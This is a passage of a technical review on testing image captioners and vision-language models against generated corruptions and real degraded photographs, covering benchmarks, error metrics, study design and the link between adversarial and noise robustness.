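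The comparison with Rashid and Rivas's captioner is indirect. Rashid and Rivas mixed clean and attacked photographs, whereas Malik and colleagues' training formula contains only attacked ones, which may explain part of the fall in the clean score. Rashid and Rivas also used a Vision Transformer with GPT-2, a larger budget and BLEU. These differences give no strong reason to expect their decoder-only model to withstand APGD, but only an attack on that model could show whether it does.

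Decoder training does help somewhat when the encoder is already robust, as in Malik and colleagues' comparison of one, three and five attack steps with AdvXLCLIP-L. With three steps, however, the clean COCO score fell from 120.31 to 112.79. Wang and colleagues started with their own robust encoder and let it change slowly while they trained the language model. Their score at 8/255 rose from 76.4 to 81.3, but the clean score fell from 120.1 to 108.6.

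## Measuring image noise with generated corruptions

Multi-step attacks show how a captioner copes with the worst change within a budget. Measuring image noise takes a different method, in which a program degrades clean test photographs by a set amount and the tester compares the model's scores before and after. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned this into a standard test for image classifiers. Their collection, ImageNet-C, applies 15 generated corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs:

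| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption has five severities, so there are 75 versions of every photograph. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Both collections are meant to estimate a classifier's average accuracy under corruption:

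$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\Pr\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big]$$

Here f(c(x)) is the label that the classifier gives to the corrupted photograph, and C is the mix of corruptions that occurs in practice.

### What happens to a pixel

With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise adds a random number n to every value:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x + n), \quad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

"Clip" returns anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Shot noise imitates light, which arrives in separate particles:

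$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{Poisson}(\lambda x)/\lambda\big)$$

A Poisson draw is a random count, here with an average of λx, so a small λ means few particles and a grainy picture. Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average over a disc D of radius r around it:

$$x'_{i,j} = \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(u,v) \in D_r} x_{i+u,\,j+v}$$

The machine learning library YAMLE contains an adaptation of the original code, with these settings for photographs larger than 64 by 64 pixels:

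| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The same in levels out of 255 | 20 | 31 | 46 | 66 | 97 |
| Shot noise, λ | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Defocus blur, r in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Even the mildest Gaussian noise far exceeds the usual adversarial budgets. It changes about 70% of the pixel values by more than 8 levels and about a fifth by more than 25.5, the higher reading of Rashid and Rivas's budget.

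The mildest shot noise changes a mid-grey value of 128 by about 23 levels and a dark value of 13 by about 7. The change to the dark value is more than half the value itself, which is why dim photographs look so grainy. At severity 5, shot noise turns every value into 0, 85, 170 or 255. The mildest defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average of about 29 pixels, and the strongest uses about 317.

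The same severity number can mean different amounts of noise in different collections. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, YAMLE's Gaussian noise has a σ of 0.04 to 0.10, so the strongest level falls between the two mildest levels for larger photographs.

The corruption names can also mislead. In this code, the brightness corruption only makes photographs brighter, so a captioner could do well on all 15 corruptions without being given an underexposed photograph. Anyone interested in dim kitchens would need to add some.

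### Two ways to count errors

Fog at severity 3 may be much harder than JPEG compression at severity 3. To put the corruptions on a comparable scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's error rates by those of AlexNet, an older network. If E is the error rate at severity s under corruption c, the corruption error of classifier f is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

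The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this over the 15 corruptions. The relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean photographs, so it compares how much the two networks lose:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{f}_{s,c} - E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

ResNet-50, a newer and more accurate network, shows how far the two can diverge. Its error rates under corruption in this table are reconstructed from rounded ratios:

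| | Clean | Gaussian noise | Brightness | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, error (%) | 43.5 | 88.6 | 56.5 | 60.7 |
| ResNet-50, error (%) | 23.9 | 71 | 32 | 47 |
| ResNet-50, corruption error (%) | | 80 | 57 | 77 |
| ResNet-50, relative corruption error (%) | | 104 | 62 | 132 |

ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet under Gaussian noise, but its error rate rises by 47 points, compared with 45 for AlexNet. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they were more accurate in general, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

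That conclusion depends partly on the formula. AlexNet classifies only 56.5% of clean photographs correctly, so it has fewer correct answers to lose. Under Gaussian noise, it loses about 80% of those answers, while ResNet-50 loses about 62% of its own. By that measure, the newer network is clearly more robust to Gaussian noise, though both lose about 30% under JPEG compression.

### From labels to captions

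The same method works for a captioner:

1. Choose a fixed set of test photographs and keep their reference captions.
2. Apply every corruption at every severity, with the same random noise for each captioner under comparison.
3. Let each captioner describe the clean and the corrupted photographs with the same settings.
4. Calculate CIDEr separately for each corruption and severity.

Testing 500 photographs under ImageNet-C's 75 settings means generating 37,500 captions per model, plus 500 for the clean photographs. This requires no gradients, so it takes less compute than a strong attack. COCO photographs vary in shape, but the Python package *imagecorruptions*, available on PyPI, extends the ImageNet-C functions to images of any size and aspect ratio.

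CIDEr isn't an error rate, so ImageNet-C's formulas don't carry over directly. The tester can report the CIDEr score on the corrupted photographs and the share of the clean score lost:

$$\text{share lost} = 1 - \frac{\text{CIDEr}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{CIDEr}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, use the same ratio for accuracy on science questions. The two measures can rank captioners in opposite order, as in this invented example:

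| | Clean CIDEr | CIDEr with grain | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captioner | 120 | 84 | 30% |
| Adversarially trained captioner | 95 | 76 | 20% |

The adversarially trained captioner loses a smaller share of its clean score on grainy photographs, so a paper could call it more robust to grain, but the ordinary captioner scores higher on both clean and grainy photographs and is the better choice for someone who wants good captions. Adversarial training often lowers the clean score, which makes the share lost look better even if no grainy photograph gets a better caption. A claim that such training helps with image noise should therefore rest on a higher score on the corrupted photographs. The share lost helps show whether a captioner does well on noisy photographs because it resists noise or because it is good at captioning in general.

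In the extreme case, a captioner that writes "a man standing in a room" for every photograph gets the same score with or without corruption. Two further checks can detect this. The first subtracts the score that a captioner gets without access to the photograph. If random captions score 0.05 BLEU and a captioner falls from 0.28 to 0.165, it has lost 41% of its score but 50% of what the photograph added to that score. The second is adapted from BRUCE, in which Rehman and Shafique measure whether a model's answers become less varied under corruption. For captions, one could count how many different sentences the model writes.

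The highest severity also needs care. *SwordBench* (2026), which tested CLIP on ImageNet-C's corruptions, left out severity 5 because it often hides the object. The reference captions describe the intact photograph, so if the corruption completely hides a dog, a captioner loses points for correctly leaving it out. Asking a few people to caption the corrupted photographs would show at which severity this problem begins.

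### Small alterations, large losses

The broadest recent test of this kind comes from Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*. They tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, using 42 alterations at three severities and 7 that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down. That makes 49 alterations and 133 settings. Their main comparison covers nine models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3) on two question sets, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. These are some of the average losses on MMBench:

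| Alteration | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Brightness reduction, high severity | 1.6 |
| Glass blur, low severity | 8.1 |
| Colours inverted | 10.1 |
| Upside down | 10.3 |

Upsampling and elastic distortion, which bends the picture locally, caused the largest losses. The largest single loss was 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B. Most alterations had little effect. At low severity, 64% to 90% of them lowered a model's MMBench score by at most one point, and only 5 to 13 of the 133 settings reduced a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its clean value.

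Saxena and colleagues conclude that visible severity is a poor guide to difficulty. Comparing mild glass blur with severe darkening is weak evidence for this, because the severity levels of different alterations aren't on a common scale. The results for glass blur alone are more convincing, since the average loss was largest at low severity and smallest at high severity. ImageNet-C's glass blur smooths the picture, swaps each pixel with a near neighbour and smooths it again. The heavier smoothing at higher severities may hide the jagged edges left by the swaps, though Saxena and colleagues set their own severities and don't offer this explanation.

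They also count how often a lower severity does more damage than the next one up. They argue that these cases reflect real model behaviour because they fixed the random seeds, but fixed seeds only remove the randomness in the corruption. The 532 MMMU-Pro questions are still a sample, and a difference of one question between two severities is enough to count as a case.

They hypothesize that the losses are large because most of these models use Vision Transformers. Resampling and bending disturb the structure within the encoder's image patches, whereas darkening and compression largely preserve it. If they are right, the same explanation should apply to the Vision Transformer in Rashid and Rivas's captioner.

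VLM-RobustBench also has a real case where the two measures disagree. Qwen3-VL-8B has a lower mean corruption error on MMBench than Qwen3-VL-4B (70.8% against 77.5%, with Gemma 3 as the reference model instead of AlexNet). But under corruption, the larger model loses 5.2% of what it gains from seeing the image, while the smaller one loses only 3.9%. In accuracy, these losses are about 2.5 points and 1.9 points. The larger model is still more accurate on corrupted images because it was 1.8 points ahead on clean ones.

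Dividing the loss by the gain from seeing the image is unreliable when that gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B gains only 7.1 points from seeing the images, and its average loss is −6.8%, so corruption seemed to help. This apparent improvement is about half a point, or two or three questions out of 532. If the model's score on the clean images was slightly low by chance, that error would affect all 133 comparisons.

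Of the 49 alterations, those that test noise, blur, low light, compression and resampling are relevant to grainy or dark photographs. Some of the others are not image noise. Phones don't invert colours, for example, and a horizontal flip can change the correct answer to a question about left and right.

### Captions under blur

VLM-RobustBench and BRUCE use multiple-choice questions, which are easier to mark than captions but may also be easier to get right when the picture is degraded. A blurred shape may be enough to choose "dog" over "car", "boat" and "lamp", but not enough to write that a brown dog is running.

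*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, with the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M on COCO captions and on questions about images. Erol then slightly blurred the images in 100 examples that both models had got right, and each model got three of them wrong.

This shows little about how much blur degrades captions. A caption counted as correct if it shared even one content word with the reference, so "a cat sleeps on the grass" would be accepted for a photograph of a dog running on the grass. Erol acknowledges that this criterion is coarse and that CIDEr would have been better. With three failures per model, the test also couldn't distinguish the two models unless they differed greatly.

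The blur was also mild. Erol used a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 and rates it at about severity 2 on the ImageNet-C scale. But his filter covers only 5 by 5 pixels, which cuts off much of the blur's spread and lowers the effective σ to about 1.3. That is closer to severity 1 in YAMLE's settings for Gaussian blur.

### Resizing and camera grain

The order of resizing and corruption can matter more than the choice of severity. If a square photograph is 640 pixels wide, shrinking it to the 224 pixels that Rashid and Rivas's captioner takes averages about eight original pixels into each new one. This reduces independent noise by a factor of nearly three:

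| Gaussian noise | Added after shrinking | Added before shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 | 20 levels | 7 levels |
| Severity 4 | 66 levels | 23 levels |

Noise added at severity 4 before an image is shrunk is only a little stronger than noise added at severity 1 afterward. Blur weakens too, since a radius of 3 pixels in the original becomes about 1 pixel. Two papers could both report "Gaussian noise, severity 3" on COCO but have tested very different noise strengths, depending on whether the noise was added before or after shrinking.

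A camera produces noise before any software shrinks the picture, so corrupting the full-size photograph is more realistic than corrupting the shrunken one. However, the settings for small images are too weak for full-size photographs, so the tester has to choose stronger ones. Either way, the paper should give the image size at which the corruption was applied.

The generated noise is also simpler than camera noise. The code draws a separate random number for each pixel and colour. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to have related noise, which forms small blotches, because the camera fills in missing colours from neighbouring sensor cells and usually smooths and compresses the picture. If the blotches are wider than about three pixels, shrinking the photograph won't average them away. Blotchy grain with a strength of twenty levels could still be near twenty when it reaches the encoder,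 while independent noise of the same strength would fall to seven. A test that adds independent noise to full-size photographs may therefore be too easy. A simple improvement would be to blur the random noise slightly, then scale it back up to the intended strength before adding it.

### Training overlap and averages

A corruption test is meant to measure how well a model performs on noise it hasn't trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers to say so if they do. They provide four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for choosing settings, so that researchers don't have to tune models on the 15 test corruptions.

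Kireev and colleagues found that training CIFAR-10 classifiers on images with Gaussian noise, which overlaps with the noise corruptions in the test, greatly raised accuracy on those corruptions but lowered it on the weather and digital ones. Average accuracy over all 15 corruptions still rose. The classifiers could also overfit to the strength of the noise. One trained only on images with σ = 0.05 had a lower loss at about that noise level than at weaker ones. Mixing in clean images and using stronger noise mostly fixed this and raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%.

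An average can also hide losses when nobody trained on the test corruptions. If a new captioner gains 10 CIDEr points on each of the three noise corruptions and loses 2 on each of the other twelve, its average still rises by 0.4. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, a denoising filter made the average worse. It raised ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because it removed fine detail from photographs that had no noise.

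The average depends on what the suite contains. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no occlusion, translation or rotation, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out. The average also weights all corruptions equally, whereas the definition of corruption robustness weights each one by how often it occurs in practice. Frost on the lens counts as much as motion blur, although most people who photograph their kitchens encounter only motion blur. The tester can report each corruption separately, then add an average weighted by how often each occurs in the photographs the captioner will receive.

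Noisy photographs rarely have just one fault. A phone picture from a dim kitchen may be dark, grainy, blurred by a moving hand and compressed for sending. ImageNet-C adds only one corruption at a time, apart from the light JPEG compression used to store the files. A captioner might handle each fault alone but fail when they occur together. The tester can generate such combinations by darkening a photograph, blurring it, adding shot noise and then compressing it, which is roughly the order in which a camera would introduce these faults.

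## Measuring image noise with real photographs

Generated corruptions imitate the faults of real photographs, but they may miss the ones that most affect a captioning model. Testers can instead use photographs with real faults caused by lighting, the camera or the photographer. The main collection of this kind for captioning is VizWiz, which contains pictures that blind people took in daily life.

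### Photographs by blind people

VizWiz began as a phone app. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) describes how a blind user took a picture and then recorded a spoken question about it, and a remote worker replied. The public collection has 39,181 of these pictures. The photographers wanted an answer and couldn't check their own shots, so the pictures have the flaws that arise in ordinary use.

Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, had five crowd workers judge each photograph. A worker either described it in one sentence or pressed a button to report that the quality was too poor to recognise the content. The worker then ticked any flaws on a list. A label counted if at least two of the five workers chose it:

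| Flaw | Share of all photographs | Share of these that are unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | 55.6% | about 19% |
| Blur | 41.0% | about 26% |
| Needs rotating | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | just over 40% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | just over 40% |
| Obstruction, such as a finger | 3.6% | just over 40% |

The 19% and 26% figures follow from the paper's other percentages. Poor exposure is rare in VizWiz, but when it occurs, it ruins a photograph more often than blur does.

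Chiu and colleagues also report that 51.6% of the photographs have flaws, even though 55.6% have bad framing. The figures probably conflict because a label counts once two workers choose it. If three workers tick "framing" and two tick "no flaws", both labels count, and the 51.6% excludes every photograph with a valid "no flaws" label. At least 55.6% of the photographs must therefore have a valid flaw label.

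The number of photographs counted as "cannot tell" depends just as much on how many workers must press the button. At least one worker pressed it for 31.5% of the photographs, at least two for 14.8%, and a majority for about 9%.

The workers' sentences also became the reference captions. According to *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, workers were instructed to describe everything that might matter to a blind person, in at least eight words, but not to describe the quality issues. A captioning model that writes "a blurry picture of a can" therefore gets no credit for "blurry".

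### Scores by quality flaw

The same paper grouped the test photographs by how many workers had pressed the button. These are the scores of one of its best captioners, a 2020 model fine-tuned on VizWiz:

| Workers who pressed the button | CIDEr | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 26.7 |
| 1 or 2 | 55.8 | 19.3 |
| 3 or 4 | 42.7 | 7.4 |

CIDEr falls by 35% from the first row to the last, and BLEU-4 falls by 72%. Some of this is probably an artefact, because the researchers removed the "cannot tell" responses before scoring. As a result, a photograph in the last row has at most two reference captions, while one in the first row can have five. BLEU rises with the number of references, so it would fall here even if the generated captions were equally good.

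Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, avoided overlap scores altogether. They took 1,859 VizWiz photographs of household products, identified each product themselves, and asked four newer models for captions. A caption counted as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right, without serious errors. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Flaws in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
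|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |

Across all 1,130 flawed photographs, GPT-4.1 got 74.9% right and Molmo 36.1%. Some of the wrong captions were specific. Gemini described a can of kidney beans in a blurred photograph as sliced strawberries in syrup.

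Newer models have replaced these four, so the percentages may be out of date. The percentages also cover only photographs in which the researchers could identify the product. Almost none of these photographs are dimly lit. Only 12 had a single flaw other than blur, framing or rotation, and Garg and colleagues left darkness out of their statistical analysis because they had too few cases.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that the flawed and flawless photographs show different things. Labels on rounded surfaces, such as cans, appear in 47% of the flawless photographs but 29% of the flawed ones. Large panels of text appear in 5% of the flawless photographs and 12% of the flawed ones. If panels of text are harder to identify, some of the drop attributed to blur in the table is due to what the photographs show.

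Garg and colleagues used a regression to adjust for both properties, and blur still had the largest effect, cutting the odds of a correct caption by 88%. For GPT-4.1, the odds fall from about 38 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1, so the estimated chance of a correct caption falls from 97% to 82%. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) also used statistics to separate the effects of individual flaws. But this kind of adjustment works only for properties that somebody recorded.

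Two of the VizWiz photographs happen to form a nearly controlled comparison. Both show a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, blurred and turned by 90 degrees. In one, half of the "M" is outside the frame, and all four models failed. In the other, the "M" is just inside the frame, and three of the four answered correctly. Since the product and the blur are nearly the same, the framing probably caused the difference.

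### One scene under many camera settings

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with the lamps on and off. They also varied the camera's ISO (the sensor's sensitivity), shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. The subject and framing stay the same, so a change in a model's score must come from the light or the camera.

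These are the accuracies of some classifiers on the test images, in percent. The last column is for the best manual setting, which the researchers picked with hindsight:

| Classifier | Original file | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

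ResNet-50 did worse with automatic exposure than with the average manual setting, even though the manual settings included very dark and very bright ones. Baek and colleagues point out that camera makers design automatic exposure to please people, so it may not suit a classifier.

A screen is flat and gives off its own light, unlike a can on a shelf. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a later collection, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, made by photographing prints instead of screens. It has six lighting conditions, compared with the earlier collection's two, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025).

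Using prints also causes problems, because print size and zoom can affect accuracy. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) printed 20 of the same source photographs and captured them in four ways. Classifiers averaged 53.9% accuracy with a small print and a wide view under automatic exposure, and 87.6% with a larger print and a closer view. On the released images of the same 20 photographs, they averaged 28.4%. The lighting wasn't identical to that of the released images, but only print size and zoom changed among the four new versions, and this moved accuracy by 34 points.

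One possible reason for the low score on the released images is that the camera set its exposure for a large white page and left the small picture in the middle too dark. Yuan and colleagues couldn't check this without the uncropped originals.

The capture method can reverse a conclusion. On the released images, a program that picks the exposure by the classifier's confidence beat automatic exposure by 49.0% to 28.4%. It did slightly worse than automatic exposure in all four new versions. It also did worse in a trial with real objects (51.4% against 62.5%), but that trial had only four objects, so it adds little on its own.

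Controlled capture isolates the effects of the camera and the light only if everything else, from the subject to the final crop, stays fixed. It also covers only the conditions that the experimenter chose to set up. VizWiz photographs include the conditions people meet in practice, but those conditions are mixed with unfamiliar subjects and bad framing.

### Blurred photographs from the web

Collections of naturally blurred images lie somewhere in between. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks and colleagues tested classifiers on Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 photographs. The researchers found the photographs by searching Flickr for the name of an ImageNet class together with the word "blurry" (*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2021).

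Hendrycks and colleagues compared four ways of improving a classifier: a larger network, self-attention, more varied distortions of the training images, and pretraining on more data. All four helped on both ImageNet-C's generated corruptions and real blurred photographs. They conclude that performance on generated corruptions can indicate robustness to real ones.

However, these photographs have no sharp counterparts, so a network could score higher on them just by being more accurate in general, as newer networks did on ImageNet-C. To tell whether it copes better with blur, we need to know what score to expect from a network with that general accuracy.

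### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure for this. They plotted each classifier's accuracy on the standard test set against its accuracy on a shifted one, such as a newly collected set of photographs. Ordinary classifiers lie close to a line, so the line predicts the shifted accuracy from the standard accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

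$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is the fitted line. Suppose ordinary models with 60%, 70% and 80% on sharp photographs get 40%, 52% and 64% on blurred ones. The line is then 1.2 times the standard accuracy, minus 32. Three further invented models show how to read the measure:

| | Sharp | Blurred | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness | Blurred ÷ sharp |
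|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 90 | 76 | 76 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Model C | 70 | 55 | 52 | +3 | 0.79 |

Model B does much better than A on blurred photographs, but only by as much as its general accuracy predicts. Model C does better than its general accuracy predicts. If C is A after special training, though, the training lowered accuracy on blurred photographs by nine points, and a user should keep A. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data, and they note that a gain over the predicted accuracy doesn't necessarily bring a gain in relative robustness, or the reverse.

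The last column shows the ratio, a different measure that sometimes goes by the same name. Ponnock (2026) uses it in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* and warns that it can rank models differently from height above the line. C is the least robust of the three models by the ratio but the most robust by height above the line. The two measures also disagreed in Ponnock's experiments, where the ratio rose steadily with longer training while the height above the line fell.

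The source of the training data seems to matter more than the amount. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the model moves along the line. CLIP, which was trained on images and text from the web, lies well above the line for classifiers trained on ImageNet.

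The same method would work for captioners, with COCO CIDEr on one axis and VizWiz CIDEr on the other. Fitting the line would require a fair number of ordinary captioners, because with only three or four, one unusual model could tilt it enough to create or remove an apparent gain.

### Do generated corruptions predict results on real photographs?

Taori and colleagues found only a weak link between robustness to generated corruptions and robustness to natural shifts. They tested different things from the study of blurred Flickr photographs, whose result seems to contradict theirs. Taori and colleagues' natural shifts included newly collected photographs, objects in unusual positions and frames from videos. Most of these aren't image noise, and there is no obvious reason training against grain should help a classifier recognise a chair lying on its side. The Flickr test used real noise, but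 only one kind, and didn't correct for general accuracy.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites later work by Laugros and colleagues (2021), who found that the link becomes much stronger with a broad range of generated corruptions.

ImageNet-ES allows a more direct test, because its shifts come from light and camera settings alone. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 with different training images. DeepAugment and AugMix are programs that distort training images in varied ways:

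| Training images | Original files | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same, plus DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Real captures, without colour changes or distortions | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |

Training on the distortions raised accuracy by 5.7 points on generated corruptions but lowered it by 1.3 points on real captures. Accuracy on the original files hardly changed, so a change in general accuracy can't explain the difference. Training on real captures greatly improved accuracy on ImageNet-ES but barely improved it on ImageNet-C.

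The loss of 1.3 points is small, and another result in the same paper was a gain. A ready-made ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix averaged 61.4% over the manual camera settings, compared with 50.2% for the plain version. But the augmented model was also trained on a larger set of photographs, which may explain the gain.

Yuan and colleagues also tested both versions of ResNet-50. With small prints, a wide view and automatic exposure, the augmented network scored 64.3% and the other version 20.0%. When they enlarged the prints, the scores were 71.0% and 70.0%. The test used only 20 photographs, but the results suggest that the training helped mainly with lost detail, and that its apparent benefit depends heavily on how much detail the test removes.

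Software that rates image quality provides similar evidence. Chiu and colleagues tried five such programs on VizWiz, and none could separate the recognisable photographs from the unrecognisable ones. They suggest that the artificial blur and noise used to develop some of the programs differ from the natural kind. A poor photograph can also be recognisable, so the programs may have failed because they measure quality rather than recognisability.

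Generated corruptions are a reasonable way to find weaknesses and rule out bad models with little effort. But a gain of a few points on them is not enough to predict a gain on real photographs, especially when the training images resembled the test corruptions.

### A small paired test set

A team that wants to know how its captioner copes with dim kitchens can photograph some. Each scene needs a sharp, well-lit shot and a degraded one:

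1. Choose scenes that resemble the photographs users will send, and put the phone on a tripod so that the camera and the subject stay in place.
2. Take the sharp shot twice. The difference between the two scores shows how much the captions vary when nothing has changed.
3. Change one thing at a time. Dim the lamp for grain, put the lens out of focus for blur, and move the phone during the exposure for motion blur. Then add a shot with the usual combination, such as a handheld picture in poor light.
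4. Record the light and the camera settings. Automatic exposure is more realistic, but the camera may choose differently each time, so fixed settings are better for isolating a cause.
5. Crop every shot of a scene at the same coordinates, and keep the subject equally large in all of them.

The captions should come from people who see only the sharp photo and haven't read the model's output. Five writers per scene would match COCO and VizWiz. Every version of the scene is then scored against the same captions, so a careless caption affects both sides of the comparison. If exact names matter, as with medicines, someone should check them against the object itself. Garg and colleagues had to identify their products again because the crowd captions weren't reliable enough. If the captioner is for blind users, they should also have a say in what the captions must contain.

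A second group should see only the degraded shots and either caption them or answer "cannot tell". The team should separately report the scenes for which most of this group answers "cannot tell".

The number of pairs depends on how much the loss varies from scene to scene. For a 95% confidence level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, a common approximation is

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

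Δ is the smallest average change worth detecting, and s is the standard deviation of the change within a pair. A pilot with about 30 scenes can provide an estimate of s. If s is 40 CIDEr points, detecting a loss of 10 points takes 126 pairs, and detecting a loss of 5 takes 502. With four kinds of degradation, 126 scenes require 630 photographs, plus the repeated sharp shots.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of photographs needed. If scores vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 60, the team would need about 565 sharp and 565 degraded photographs of unrelated scenes to detect the same 10-point difference. But twenty degraded shots of one kettle don't count as twenty pairs, because they mostly repeat the same result.

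The same formula applies if people mark the captions right or wrong. If 15% of the pairs go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right, the average loss is ten percentage points, s is about 0.44, and the team needs about 150 pairs.

Finding out which of two captioners loses less takes more scenes than measuring the loss of one. If their losses are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 40, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 57, which doubles the number of pairs needed to about 250. The same scenes will often be hard for both captioners, so the pilot may show that fewer pairs are enough.

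The team should take CIDEr's word weights from a large collection such as COCO and keep them fixed for every captioner and shot. If the weights came from only 126 kitchen scenes, "kettle" could count as a common word and get too little weight.

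## Whether adversarial robustness carries over to image noise

A captioner can resist attacks and describe grainy photographs well without the first causing the second. For one very simple kind of model, though, resistance to FGSM provably protects against grain.

### The linear case

Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and answers correctly whenever the total score is positive. FGSM lowers this score by

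$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Gaussian noise moves the score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With three weights of 0.90, −0.02 and 0.30, the sum of the absolute values is 1.22 and the square root of the sum of squares is 0.95, so FGSM moves the score only a little further than noise of the same size. But with 150,528 weights drawn from a normal distribution, FGSM moves the score about 310 times as far as noise typically does. To match an FGSM change of one level out of 255, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 310 levels, more than the whole range of a pixel.

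This means that robustness to attacks should help against noise, although tolerance of noise offers little protection against attacks. If a linear model withstands FGSM at 1/255, noise can cause an error only if it moves the score as far as noise with a standard deviation of 310 levels typically would. The strongest Gaussian noise in the ImageNet-C settings has a standard deviation of 97 levels, so it would have to push the score 3.2 standard deviations the wrong way, which happens less than once in a thousand tries.

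FGSM finds the worst possible change to a linear model's input. A gain against FGSM would therefore be real robustness, and it would also help with image noise.

### From noise errors to nearby errors

The same reasoning gives a distance. Measure the length of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and suppose that a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones at distance d from the photograph. Gaussian noise crosses that boundary with some probability μ, and the two are linked by

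$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. These are the distances for σ = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Noisy copies that the model gets wrong | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 |

Typical noise on a photograph with 150,528 values has a length of 38.8. A model that classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly therefore misclassifies some image only 0.23 away from the original, about 1/167 of the typical noise length.

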